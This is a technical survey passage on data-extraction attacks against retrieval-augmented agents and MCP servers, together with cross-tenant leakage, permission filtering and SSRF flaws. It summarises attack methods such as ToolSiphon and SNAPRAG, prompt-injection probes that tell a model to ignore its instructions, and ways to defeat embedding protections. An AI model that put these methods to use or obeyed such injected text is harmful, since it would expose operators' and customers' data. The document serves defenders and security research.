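Both of ToolSiphon's techniques improve the attack. On three of the collections, coverage was 16.7% with neither technique, 29.0% with only the targeting phrases and 56.7% with only the copied items. The 56.7% figure overstates the attack's success, because the agent often used the wrong tools and textual recovery was only 24%. With both techniques, coverage was 68.7% and textual recovery was 80%.

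Zang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary use would expose the collection as quickly as the ToolSiphon attack. On the medical collection, 200 questions from a public health dataset recovered 24% of the records and 200 expert-level exam questions recovered 41%, compared with 82% for ToolSiphon. Even 1,000 exam questions recovered only 53%. Ordinary questions recover less because people return to the same subjects, whereas the attack targets material it hasn't yet retrieved.

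### Larger collections and commercial platforms

A budget of one question per record is generous, so the headline result is weak evidence for how well the method works on a large collection. When the researchers kept the budget at 200 questions and enlarged the source, performance held steady up to 500 records, then declined at 700 and 1,000. If each question triggered one search that returned five of the support company's 50,000 chunks, 200 questions could expose at most 2% of the collection.

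But the result does apply to a company that uploads a few hundred internal documents to a custom chatbot, and to a thief who wants only part of a large collection, such as the paid guides for one product. In both cases, the agent slows the attacker but doesn't stop them.

The attack also worked on private agents that Zang and colleagues built on three commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify. The agents had the same tools and were told not to disclose their source material. Two hundred questions still recovered substantial parts of the collections on all three platforms, though less of some collections on GPTs. In separate tests, using the stronger GPT-5.4 as the agent's model gave no clear protection.

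A more promising obstacle was a second tool with the same function but different records. Replacing both related tools with such lookalikes reduced the combined score from 0.75 to 0.13, because ToolSiphon could no longer identify the source of the records it collected. However, an attacker who only wants to build a rival service can keep the records from all the tools.

### A caller who receives the chunks directly

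In ToolSiphon, Zang and colleagues exclude attackers who can call the retrieval tool themselves. An external MCP client can call `search` with its own query and receive the chunks word for word. It doesn't have to get an agent to choose the tool or send a particular query, and it has no paraphrased answers to piece together. ToolSiphon's results therefore understate the risk for a public retrieval server.

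Attacks on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) come closer to this case. In a simple RAG application, every question goes to the search software, and a model answers from the results. An attacker has to make the search return new chunks and then get the model to repeat them. *LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2026) tested six such attacks and found that total leakage was close to the product of the success rates of these two steps.

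The second rate varies widely between models. One attack on a collection of corporate emails extracted 88.3% of the maximum its 200 queries could have returned when the model was Gemini 3 Flash, but only 6.8% when it was DeepSeek-V3. For a retrieval server, the second rate is effectively 100% because an MCP client doesn't have to persuade any model, so a study in which the model refused to copy shouldn't reassure an operator.

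In one test in *SNAPRAG* (Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues, 2026), the attack needed 453 queries to recover half of a collection through a model's answers. It needed 412 when the attacker received the retrieved chunks themselves, as an MCP server would provide them.

SNAPRAG is for attackers who can make only a few queries. It creates new queries by replacing some of the words in a chunk it has already extracted, using an embedding model (software that converts text into numbers) on the attacker's own computer. Each new query has to differ from the original chunk and from the other queries derived from it, which spreads the searches across the collection. The attack doesn't use a language model to write its queries. It adds an instruction to each query to repeat the retrieved text, but a direct MCP client could leave that instruction out.

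Coşğun and colleagues tested it on five collections of 1,000 passages, using small open models that mostly followed the instruction. The first three attacks below ran for 2,000 queries and the last two for 1,000. The random column uses the previous section's formula for searches that return chunks at random.

| Collection | Chunks per query | Queries to recover half | Same, if results were random | Recovered by the end | Recovered with a safety filter | Queries blocked by the filter |
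|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical passages | 3 | 997 | 231 | 69.7% | 58.0% | 16.7% |
| Wikipedia | 5 | 942 | 138 | 68.5% | 50.7% | 40.8% |
| Mixed subjects | 5 | 453 | 138 | 79.3% | 75.3% | 10.8% |
| COVID-19 research | 10 | 219 | 69 | 92.1% | 91.8% | 6.7% |
| Scientific papers | 10 | 208 | 69 | 96.9% | 96.3% | 1.2% |

So a real attack took three to seven times as many queries as the random model predicts. If that ratio held for 50,000 chunks, copying half of the support company's collection at 500 searches a day would take about three to seven weeks instead of one. This estimate is extrapolated from much smaller collections, since the largest in the three studies that measured this kind of coverage had 2,000 documents.

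The last part of a collection takes the most queries to extract. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes RAGCrawler, an attack that maps the facts it has extracted and queries for the missing ones. The paper's motivating example is also a paid support assistant. If RAGCrawler has extracted the fixes for two faults but not for a third, it queries for the third. On 1,000 scientific papers, RAGCrawler needed 457 queries to reach half the collection, 1,163 to reach 70% and 3,330 to reach 90%.

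A thief may not need to extract the entire knowledge base. Yao and colleagues built copies of the service from what RAGCrawler extracted in 1,000 queries, and the copies could answer between 38% and 53% of test questions. Coverage alone doesn't determine a copy's value. The IKEA attack reached 51.3% of the scientific papers, but the copy built from its results could answer fewer than 2% of the questions.

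### Which attacks suit a direct caller

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) compared six attacks under the same conditions. One of its measures, which covers only the search step, is the share of all returned results that were new to the attacker. A score of 100% would mean no result repeated.

IKEA scored 24.5%. CopyBreak, a later version of RAG-Thief, which guesses the text before or after a stolen passage, scored 26.5%. A much cruder attack, which chose random points typical of English prose and assembled words near them, scored 56.9%. Making each query also differ from the earlier ones raised its score to 71.8%.

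IKEA scores lower, but its natural questions are hard for a model or a filter to recognise as an attack. That disguise has little value against an MCP server that returns chunks for any string, so the crude attack is probably the better choice there. An operator who looks only for sophisticated questions might miss near-gibberish queries that copy the collection faster.

The attack rankings are less reliable than they appear. Yao and colleagues found that RAG-Thief reached 13.1% of the COVID-19 collection in 1,000 queries. Coşğun and colleagues recreated that test with the same model family, search software and budget, and RAG-Thief reached 86.2%. Researchers usually tune their own attack more carefully than the ones they compare it with. It is safer for defenders to plan around the highest result anyone has obtained, since attackers can use the better version too.

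### Filtering queries and answers

Operators often start by trying to recognise hostile questions. Zang and colleagues blocked words such as "copy" and "repeat", but coverage of the medical records fell only from 82% to 77%. ToolSiphon rarely needs such words. A language model that judged each question's intent did better, but much of the collection still leaked. A similar detector tested by Yao and colleagues flagged 1.07% of RAGCrawler's questions.

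Qi and colleagues had more success with an intent detector, which blocked most queries that openly asked the model to repeat its sources. But a direct MCP client has no reason to include such a request. It sends search terms such as "invoice export error", which look the same whether they come from a customer or an attacker.

SNAPRAG's results with a filter, in the table above, come from Llama Guard 3, a general safety model that checked the query and the answer along with the retrieved passages. It had a noticeable effect on two of the five collections and almost none on the last two. The filter did not check for theft. About half of its blocks on the Wikipedia collection were for hate, and most of those on the biomedical passages were for specialised advice. Honest questions that retrieved the same passages would probably trigger many of the same blocks, so a medical information service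 using this filter could annoy its users and barely slow a thief.

One precaution made the attacks more effective. Yao and colleagues had a model rewrite each question before the search to clarify it and remove any hostile intent. RAGCrawler's average coverage rose from 69% to 74% because the clearer questions found more varied documents. RAG-Thief's rose from 15% to 58% because the rewriting removed the conspicuous instructions that had been hindering it.

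A retrieval server can also refuse to return weak matches. Ordinary search returns the ten closest chunks even if none is very close, which helps a caller who sends near-gibberish. Qi and colleagues set a minimum similarity score, which cut the crude random attack's share of new results from 56.9% to 28.7%. The natural questions used in the IKEA and CopyBreak attacks mostly passed. A stricter minimum stopped nearly every attack, but the search also missed many passages that honest users needed. This is still one of the few tested defences that works when callers query the server directly, and a low minimum does little harm. It hurts customers who describe a problem vaguely, who are often those who most need help.

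### Limits on volume and unusual patterns

A cap on calls per minute does nothing against SNAPRAG because the attacker's computer needs time to prepare queries. Coşğun and colleagues' runs averaged one query every 1.6 to 7.3 minutes. Daily caps can work, but their protection is proportional to the size of the collection. At 500 calls a day, SNAPRAG would recover half of any of the 1,000-passage collections within two days. A much lower cap would also block honest users who make many calls.

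Charging for each call is a milder limit because light users pay almost nothing. Yao and colleagues cite Google's Vertex AI Search, which charges $20 per 1,000 requests. At that rate, copying half of the support company's collection would cost roughly $210 to $470, which would deter a curious customer but not a competitor.

Yao et al. and Zang et al. both argue that defenders should examine an account's whole history, because each question looks harmless by itself. A retrieval server can do this by counting the distinct chunks it has sent to each account. The count would barely grow for a customer who reads the same twenty articles all year, but it would grow with almost every search a thief makes.

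ToolSiphon recovered twice as many medical records as the same number of exam questions did, which suggests that such a count would help detect theft but would sometimes be wrong. A consultant's agent that surveys every article on a product before a migration could be mistaken for a thief, and a thief could avoid notice by spreading the questions across ten accounts. If a count is high, the company could ask the customer what they are doing before blocking them, which would disrupt honest users less but take up staff time.

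If the company runs its own agent, it can also monitor the agent's answers. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) proposes placing random marker strings in the retrieved chunks and checking whether they appear in the model's output. The paper reports stronger protection than earlier defences, with negligible effects on speed and the quality of ordinary answers. The method suits attacks that make the model copy the chunks, but it may be less effective against ToolSiphon, which can learn from paraphrased answers. A company whose server sends chunks to someone else's agent can't use this check, because it never sees the answers.

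### Giving shorter answers

An agent that reveals less in each answer makes the attacker ask more questions. The most effective general defence Zang and colleagues tried was instructing the agent to answer briefly and refuse requests for its sources. Coverage fell from 82% to 58% for the medical records, from 59% to 42% for the emails and from 74% to 63% for the statutes. The attack still recovered a large part of each collection because its questions seldom looked like requests for sources.

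The company could go further and let the model see only part of each passage. *Mitigating Database Leakage in RAG Systems with Keyword-Grounded Fact Substitution* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. Giving the model only keywords leaked the least but made answers to complex questions much worse. A short list of relevant facts best balanced leakage against answer quality. For technical support, even a list of facts can lose too much detail, since customers may need an exact command.

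These methods work on the text a model reads or writes, so they don't automatically protect a server that returns raw chunks. The nearest equivalent for such a server is to return fewer chunks per search. In Yao and colleagues' tests on the COVID-19 collection, 1,000 queries reached more than 60% of the documents when each search retrieved 20, but about 28% when each retrieved five. With the lower limit, honest agents would need extra searches and would sometimes miss a passage that ranked sixth.

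The company could also rewrite the whole collection in advance, so that even a direct caller never receives the original text. Qi and colleagues tested this approach, known as SAGE, and it reduced leakage through answers more than the other methods that act on the text. They consider its cost a serious limitation, estimating $217.50 for 112,000 medical consultations and $6,097 for 517,000 emails. At the same costs per record, rewriting 50,000 chunks would cost about $97 to $590, depending on their length, which most software companies could afford. Checking that the rewritten instructions are still correct would cost more, and a thief would still get the meaning of the originals.

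### What permissions can stop

Zang and colleagues also divided three of their collections into Normal, Plus and Pro records, and had the tool's own software check the account's level before each search. In the nine combinations they tested, ToolSiphon recovered nothing above the attacker's level, but it still recovered an average of 68.6% within the permitted levels. Permissions can therefore keep a free account away from the paid guides, but a paying customer can still copy them.

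Many tools may lack even that protection. The researchers had a language model read the documentation of 1,938 MCP tools that return information, and 65.3% described no restriction by user, role, customer or record. Missing documentation doesn't prove that a check is missing, so they also examined the code of 735 official Dify plugins and found no such check in 560 (76.2%). What a caller can copy through one of these plugins depends mainly on the plugin's credential, which may give access to the entire collection.

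## Searches that return another customer's documents

On 1 May 2025 Asana, which sells software for planning and tracking work, released an MCP server that let AI assistants read and update its customers' projects. On 4 June the company discovered that the server could show some customers' data to other users of the server. In a quarterly report to investors, Asana attributed the problem to a flaw in how it had implemented the feature.

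Asana told customers that MCP users at other organisations could have seen data from "projects, teams, tasks, and other Asana objects", according to a notice quoted by the security company UpGuard (2025). Those users' own permissions still limited which kinds of object they could reach, but not which organisation's objects. Asana told the news site BleepingComputer that the flaw affected roughly 1,000 of its more than 130,000 paying customers, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. UpGuard found no indication that anyone had exploited the flaw or looked at another organisation's data, but Asana asked customers to check what they had retrieved and delete anything that wasn't theirs.

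Asana took the server offline, fixed the code and restored service on 17 June. It also reset every connection to the server, so each customer had to reconnect manually. IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025), a copy of the company's status updates, shows that Asana's status page described the outage as maintenance from 5 June and did not mention a bug until 16 June, the day Asana notified the affected customers.

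The exact cause is not public. The SANS security newsletter *NewsBites* attributes the flaw to incomplete access control between customers, and a later quarterly report from Asana only repeats the original sentence. Adding an MCP server to an existing product opens a second route to data that the main application already protects, and that route needs the same checks. Asana has since replaced the server with a version whose access tokens work nowhere else, according to its documentation. This limits what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the server must still check which customer's data a valid token may reach.

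### Relevance is not permission

Asana's customers are tenants, meaning customers or units whose data is held in a shared system. Sharing a system is cheaper than running a separate one for each tenant, but search software ranks passages by how well they match the query, and a good match can belong to any tenant. Arceo and Narsing (2026), both of the software company Red Hat, call this the relevance–authorization gap in *Securing the Agent*.

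They define a safe search as one that returns only this set of documents:

{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit}

Here D is the whole collection, q the query, u the user and θ the lowest acceptable relevance. P is the access policy, which permits or denies each user access to each document. A returned document must have a relevance to q of at least θ, and P must permit u to see it. Keyword search, semantic search and combinations of the two check only relevance.

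The support company's old tickets show why the second test matters. Suppose each customer may read only its own tickets. Hundreds of customers have reported in much the same words that invoices will not export, so the closest match to one customer's question is often another customer's ticket. That ticket may contain the other customer's name, configuration and error logs. The MCP server's `search` function needs the same ownership condition that the web application's fixed query included.

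Arceo and Narsing add the missing test with attribute-based access control (ABAC), in which the server compares facts about the user, such as team, project or role, with labels on the document. Their open-source software, OGX, grants access only if the user owns the document or the user's attributes match its labels. The server labels each document when it first takes it in, and every chunk cut from the document inherits those labels.

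### What happened with and without the check

The researchers created three artificial tenants, for finance, engineering and legal staff, and gave each 100 documents on partly overlapping subjects. They then sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another department's documents. These queries returned at least one chunk the user had no right to see 98–100% of the time without permission checks, and never with attribute-based access control (ABAC).

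The first figure comes from probes that deliberately asked for forbidden documents, which a search engine that does not filter by owner will find. It does not show that nearly every ordinary search leaks. In a separate test with artificial embeddings, where different tenants' documents closely resembled each other, 52% of queries leaked. The rate in a real system would depend on how much the tenants' subjects overlap, and the support company's customers all write about the same product.

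Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 queries containing prompt injections, such as claims to be an administrator or orders to ignore earlier instructions. They ran every test in four setups, with the check on or off and the agent's loop of model calls and tool calls running on the client or the server.

| Agent loop | Permission check | Injection probes that leaked | Median response time for permitted queries |
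|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 72 of 90 | 3.6 s |
| Client | Yes | 0 of 90 | 3.4 s |
| Server | No | 56 of 90 | 7.5 s |
| Server | Yes | 0 of 90 | 6.4 s |

In the unchecked arrangements, ordinary relevance ranking caused the leaks, not the injections. It returned the documents whatever else the query contained. The check stopped all 90 because it compares the user's attributes with the document's labels and ignores the query's wording.

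Running the loop on the client's side with the check on looks just as safe in the table, but a hostile client could call an unchecked search instead. Arceo and Narsing therefore recommend moving the whole loop to the server, which added about three seconds per response and roughly halved the number of queries the system could handle under heavy load. An MCP operator usually can't do this, because the host runs the loop on the user's side. The support company can still put the check inside `search` and `fetch`, and offer no unchecked route to the store.

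The check added about 19 milliseconds to a search, 14 of which were spent confirming the user's identity with an authentication server. Nobody would notice that delay alongside a model call lasting several seconds.

The check moved the first correct result to the top of the list for every query by removing other tenants' documents from above it. Precision, the share of returned results that are relevant, rose from 0.200 to 0.433 because the check left shorter lists. Each query had about one relevant document, so a full list of five scores 0.200 at best. When the researchers gave each tenant a separate index, the correct result also came first every time, but precision stayed at 0.200 because the list was full again.

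### Filtering during the search or afterwards

A server can retrieve the best matches from the whole collection and then remove those the user may not read, or it can have the store search only permitted documents. Database engineers call the second predicate pushdown.

Suppose a customer's agent asks the support company's server for ten tickets about invoice exports. The store picks the ten best matches from all tenants, and eight belong to other customers. A filter that runs after the search deletes those eight and returns two. The customer may have another dozen useful tickets ranked between 15th and 80th, but the store never passed them to the filter. If the filter runs as part of the search instead, the store ranks only this customer's tickets and returns the best ten.

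Servers that filter results after the search usually compensate by fetching more candidates than they need. To return k results, the server fetches αk candidates. If a share h of those are hidden from the user, αk(1 − h) remain, which is fewer than k whenever h is greater than 1 − 1/α, the threshold given in *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026). In the example, h is 80%, so the server would have to fetch five times as many candidates as it needs.

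| Share of candidates the user may not read | Candidates needed for ten results |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20 |
| 80% | 50 |
| 95% | 200 |
| 99% | 1,000 |

A fixed multiple therefore works for some queries and fails for others. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* points out that the worst queries determine how often lists fall short, so a low average share of hidden documents gives little assurance that lists will be full. For the support company, the worst queries are about common faults, because customers ask about these most and other customers' tickets take up many of the top results.

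Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with a store that cannot filter during the search, fetching five times as many candidates as they needed. Recall, the share of the correct documents that the search returned, was perfect with 100 chunks in the collection. It fell to 10% with 1,000 chunks, 1% with 10,000 and 0.2% with 50,000, the size of the support company's knowledge base. The results never included a forbidden document, but at the largest size they included hardly any permitted ones either. Recall should be higher when tenants write about different subjects. Arceo and Narsing recommend stores that filter during the search, such as pgvector, Qdrant and Milvus, and report that these keep full recall at every size.

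Late filtering also leaves less room for mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says it is insufficient alone, because the store has already released the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. Anything that handles results before the filter, such as a cache or a debugging log, may keep a copy. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of such defences, cites a study in which fetching first and checking afterwards exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries, whereas Arceo and Narsing's late filter leaked nothing. The most likely explanation is that the study cited in the survey measured exposure when text left the store, and Arceo and Narsing measured it when text left the server.

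Filtering during the search relies on labels stored beside the chunks, which can be out of date. If the company withdraws a customer's access to a guide, it has to update the labels on every chunk of that guide, and the search may use the old ones for a while. A check after the search can consult the current permission records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* uses both methods in its example of an insurance officer who may open one claim but not another, and adds a physically separate index for the most restricted documents. The support company could likewise filter tickets by owner during the search, check each result again before returning it, and keep staff notes in a separate index.

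Some databases can enforce the condition themselves through row-level security, which applies an access rule to every row whenever anyone queries the database. The survey cites a test in which this reduced leakage between tenants from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries, but that is a difference of about two queries and could easily be chance. The better argument for row-level security is that it still protects customers' documents when a developer forgets the filter in `search`.

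Giving each group of users a separate index avoids filtering but duplicates any documents the groups share. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) finds that partitions work better when a user may read only a small part of the collection, and that one shared index with late filtering is more efficient when the user may read most of it. At the support company, every customer can read the public help articles, so those belong in one shared index. Each customer's tickets are a tiny fraction of all tickets, so they suit a partition.

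### What a short list reveals

The two results in the worked example are incomplete, and they also reveal that other companies have filed tickets on the same subject. Without a minimum similarity score, the search always finds ten chunks, so a customer who can read at least ten tickets but receives two can tell that the server removed the other eight. The customer also learns roughly how many of the other companies' tickets rank above their own.

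That is hardly a secret for invoice exports. But a competitor with an ordinary account could search for "data loss after upgrade", "security breach" or the name of an unannounced product, and compare the lengths of the lists without ever seeing a forbidden ticket.

*Entity-Collision* (2026) describes this problem in software that stores memories for several agents. The software's search collected a limited pool of candidates from all users' documents before checking permissions. If one user, Bob, had enough documents on a subject to fill the pool, another user, Alice, got an empty list even though her own documents matched. Bob's private documents could keep Alice from finding her own, and she could infer something about what Bob had stored from the empty list.

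The rankings also leaked information about other users' documents. The software ranked all candidates in a shared pool and calculated their final scores from those ranks, so Bob's documents affected the scores and order of Alice's. The developers fixed this by dropping other users' documents before combining the ranks and renumbering the rest. In their tests, Alice's results were identical with and without Bob's collection. Renumbering can't recover documents that never entered the pool, so a server where many users' documents cover the same subjects also needs to apply permissions when it collects candidates.

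The support company can close most of this gap by filtering during the search, since the list is then as long as the customer's own tickets allow. It should also avoid returning totals, ranks or scores calculated over the whole collection. Response times can still differ slightly when the store skips many hidden documents, and Arceo and Narsing exclude timing attacks from their guarantee.

### Whose permissions the server checks

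In the condition for a safe search, u must be the person who asked. Many agents call tools with their own credential, which all their users share. If the support company's server passes the policy the identity `support-agent`, which may read all tickets, P(u, d) permits all ten results and the filter removes nothing. This is the confused deputy problem again, and a better search engine or a stricter policy language won't fix it because the server is checking the wrong user's permissions.

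The over-broad database credentials that Ma and colleagues found make the mistake more serious, because the store won't block a search that returns another customer's documents. Scopes don't prevent it either, since `tickets:read` doesn't specify whose tickets can be read.

The server has to take the customer's identity from the verified token on every request and turn it into the attributes the access policy needs. OGX, for example, translates claims from the company's login system into roles, teams and projects. The server should not rely on a `customer_id` argument to the `search` tool, because the model writes the arguments and a hostile caller can write them too.

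MCP has authorization rules, but none for deciding which of 50,000 chunks a particular customer may read. The operator has to decide that. Arceo and Narsing's complaint that MCP defines what an agent can do but not who may do it is too harsh given the existing rules, but it is fair about access to individual chunks.

Even a correct permission check applies only at the moment of the search. If a customer's employee loses access to a project at noon, chunks that an agent retrieved in the morning may remain in the agent's conversation. Arceo and Narsing's system checks permissions again at each turn and stores each tenant's conversations separately. An MCP server can refuse the employee's next request, but it can't remove text from a host that somebody else runs.

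### What the guarantee depends on

Arceo and Narsing claim zero leakage for any set of queries, but only under four assumptions:

- The login system assigns each token to the right tenant.
- Each document gets the correct owner when it enters the collection, and that label never changes.
- The model may leak anything it reads, so the server must remove forbidden text before the model receives it.
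- A store that offers filtering during the search applies the filters correctly.

Given these assumptions, the guarantee follows almost by definition. The experiments show that the software implements its policy correctly, but they barely tested the first assumption, because they used a simple mock-up instead of a real login system. A fault in the login system could cause an exposure like Asana's even with ABAC in place, because the server would fetch the documents that the policy allows for the wrong customer.

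The second assumption is hard to keep true in a working company. Staff merge tickets, customers buy each other, and somebody turns an internal note into a public article. Wrong labels matter, too. *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that one group of defences remained vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5–10% of the documents' labels. The support company would benefit from testing its labels regularly, for instance by planting a distinctive document in one test account and searching for it from another.

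The threat model excludes attackers who have taken over the server, insiders with access to the infrastructure, attacks through timing or shared caches, and anything the model learned in training. It covers only documents the user should not see, so it also excludes customers who copy guides they have paid for.

### Hiding the embeddings themselves

Filters leave document embeddings unaltered, so whoever hosts the store can read them. Some researchers have tried to build the separation between tenants into the embeddings themselves.

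An embedding represents a passage as a list of numbers, usually several hundred. The numbers are coordinates that define an arrow from a central point, and passages with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The search engine scores each document by the angle between its arrow and the query's, giving 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

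The support company could give each customer a secret rotation and apply it to that customer's embedding vectors before storing them. The angles between customer A's vectors stay the same, so A's searches work as before if the server also rotates A's query. Customer B's vectors have an unrelated rotation. In a space of several hundred dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly always close to a right angle, so B's documents score near 0 for A's query.

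A second method adds coordinates, called an anchor, to each arrow. The anchor is the same for all of one customer's documents and points in a different direction for each customer. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (Nouyep, Puys and Salva, 2026) shows how large the anchor must be. If the original arrows have length 1 and the anchor has length M, two arrows from the same customer whose original similarity was s score (s + M²)/(1 + M²). Since s is never below −1, that score is at least (M² − 1)/(1 + M²). Two arrows from different customers score at most 1/(1 + M²), so every document of the right customer ranks above every other document when M² is greater than 2. With M = 2, the lowest possible score for the right customer is 0.6 and the highest for anyone else is 0.2.

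The researchers tested three published mechanisms and a combination of two of them on 3,600 medical documents under nine access policies. Without protection or filtering, every query returned at least one unauthorised document, and about 86% of all returned chunks were unauthorised. With any of the mechanisms or the combination, both figures fell to zero, and searches found as many of the right documents as they did when a filter removed unauthorised ones beforehand.

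That result may not hold for customers with few documents. The transformations change the order of the results, but a search for the top ten still returns ten. If a customer has only six tickets, the last four places will go to other customers' documents unless the server also sets a minimum score or checks ownership. Each policy in the test had 400 documents, so the problem could not arise there.

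The method can also keep customers' documents separate but fail to find the relevant ones. One scheme used a very large anchor value designed for a different distance measure. With the angle-based measure common in retrieval systems, the anchor reduced the differences between documents until the computer could no longer tell them apart. Recall fell to 2%, but isolation still held, so a security test alone would not have caught the failure.

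Nouyep and colleagues also found that anyone who can see the transformed embeddings, such as the company hosting the database, can sort them by policy without a key. A standard clustering program recovered the groups almost perfectly, because each secret transformation shifts its whole group in a distinctive direction. On the unprotected embeddings, the same program did no better than chance. The host could count the groups and the documents in each, but it would not learn the customers' names this way.

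An attacker with enough pairs of original and transformed embeddings could also use a standard fitting method to estimate the secret transformation and recover the original embeddings. Between 200 and 400 pairs were enough to reproduce at least 80% of the correct top-ten results. Longer embeddings gave little extra protection, because most of the variation lay along relatively few directions. Recovered embeddings are sensitive because researchers have previously reconstructed text from embeddings.

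An attacker could use the same kind of pairs to forge a query that the database would treat as coming from another tenant. For mechanisms that gave each tenant a separate secret, this took 500 pairs with 384-dimensional embeddings and up to 1,800 with 1,024-dimensional ones. One mechanism used the same rotation for every tenant and changed only the anchor, so an attacker could learn the rotation from 200 to 300 of their own pairs and then needed only one pair from the target.

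These attacks require the attacker to be a legitimate user who gets the target's pairs by colluding with the database host, and who can send a transformed query to the database without going through the trusted server. An ordinary MCP caller only sends and receives text, and never handles an embedding. For the support company, secret transformations would mainly guard against its database host and add little protection against callers. The server still has to choose a customer's key based on the caller's identity, so misidentifying the caller would expose the wrong documents, just as it would with a filter.

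Nouyep and colleagues suggest that the trusted server should authenticate each transformed query before the database accepts it, which would block forged queries. Changing the secrets regularly would limit how many useful pairs anyone could collect. They have not tested either measure. They also suggest that cryptographic search may be better for a company that must keep the embeddings themselves confidential.

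## Retrieval servers that can be made to fetch internal addresses

Permission checks on documents control what a retrieval server reads from its own collection. Many servers also download pages or files from web addresses. A caller who chooses the address can use the server to reach machines they can't reach directly. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery (SSRF).

Suppose the support company lets `fetch` accept web addresses as well as document identifiers, so that agents can read the outside pages its help articles link to. The server runs inside the company's private network because it has to reach the data store. A firewall blocks connections from the internet, but not connections between machines on the network. An attacker calls `fetch` with the address of an internal administration page. The server requests the page, the internal machine responds because the request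 came from inside the network, and `fetch` returns the text to the attacker.

The most valuable target is often the cloud metadata service, which gives programs on a rented server details about that server, including credentials for the company's cloud account. Its internal address is the same on all the big cloud platforms, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes server-side request forgery (SSRF) as an old web flaw that now appears in MCP servers, and warns that one mishandled address in such a server can give an attacker a foothold in a cloud account.

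Ordinary web applications can also be made to fetch internal addresses. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* that attackers were exploiting this flaw in MLflow, a widely used AI platform, in August 2026. But the support company's old search form accepted only words, so its programmers never had to consider which addresses a customer might make the server fetch. A retrieval server routinely fetches documents, and the address may come from an unknown caller or from a model that has read hostile text.

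### Five fixes reported in October 2026

In October 2026, independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin wrote that five organisations had fixed SSRF flaws he had reported in their MCP servers. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists them as Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang, Indonesia.

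The evidence is strongest for Google because it wrote the public record of its own flaw, MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). Google's toolbox lets agents query databases and web services. The faulty component cleaned up the text that callers supplied, but it didn't check the IP address it was connecting to, and it followed redirects, which are replies that send a program to another address. A caller who controlled only part of the path could therefore trigger a redirect on the intended web service and send the toolbox to another machine, including an internal one.

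Google scored the flaw 8.0 out of 10 because an attacker could reach it over a network without an account or any action by a user. According to the MITRE record, hostile text in data could also lead an agent to supply the path. When NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026) appeared in the US government's vulnerability database, it listed Google's score but no separate official one. Google's score already reflects a reduction because nobody had reported an exploit, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA also noted no exploitation at the end of July. Versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 had the flaw. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against attackers who change where a domain name points. Google credited Mohiuddin with the discovery.

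The details of the other cases come from Mohiuddin, as Stanciuc reports them. JPMorgan's documentation search server had two tools that fetched content. One checked the address against a list of allowed domains, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. Mohiuddin rates the flaw medium and writes that JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed it and deployed a fix. Weaviate restricted the addresses in its Google module to Google's own hosts.

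DINUM runs the official MCP server for France's open-data platform, and Mohiuddin writes that it fetched addresses supplied with the data. According to its developer notes on data.gouv.fr, the server needs no API key because its tools are read-only, so anyone could call it. That reasoning holds for public data but not for SSRF, which needs only a tool that reads. In November 2025, according to data.gouv.fr's *Changelog* (2025), the developers added a tool for downloading and parsing dataset files. The flaw may have been in that tool. If so, an attacker might not have needed to call the server, and could have published a dataset with an internal address and waited for someone's agent to open it.

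Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases support that prediction. They can't establish how common the flaw is, because he was looking for it and the list of successful reports excludes servers without it. JPMorgan's case also counts slightly against the claim that the protocol makes the flaw likely. Its developers copied the component from an Amazon Web Services project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, and their changes introduced the flaw. Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still had open findings in October.

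### When the server is the attacker

The Model Context Protocol security guide mainly uses "SSRF" for the reverse attack, in which a hostile server makes an honest client fetch an internal address. Before logging in, a client fetches a metadata document from an address the server gives it. A hostile server can give an internal address instead, or put internal addresses in the document, because the client will fetch those too.

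Billieres found that the official Python and TypeScript software kits fetched the first of these addresses immediately, without checking that it belonged to the server's own domain. The attack is blind, so the attacker doesn't directly receive the internal machine's reply, but according to the guide, details can leak through later error messages. A related flaw in the Python kit let hostile servers redirect login exchanges and steal credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026). Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 of the kit fixed this flaw.

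These attacks threaten users who connect to unfamiliar servers and companies that host assistants for those users. An honest operator, such as the support company, faces a different risk during login. When a client identifies itself by a web address, the authorization server fetches the document at that address. The Model Context Protocol guide notes that an unknown client could supply a private address. Even if the support company removed every web address from `fetch`, its login system could still have SSRF.

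### How the defences fail

The surest defence is never to fetch an address that a caller supplies. The Amazon project worked that way, and so would the support company's `fetch` if it accepted only the identifiers of stored documents. The company could download the linked pages when it builds the collection. But if customers could add links through their tickets, the download program would need the same protection.

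A server that must fetch outside pages can use a list of allowed destinations. This suits the support company, whose help articles might link to only a few dozen sites, but not a general web reader. A page on an allowed site can also redirect the server elsewhere. Developers also have to apply the list to every tool, which JPMorgan's developers did not do.

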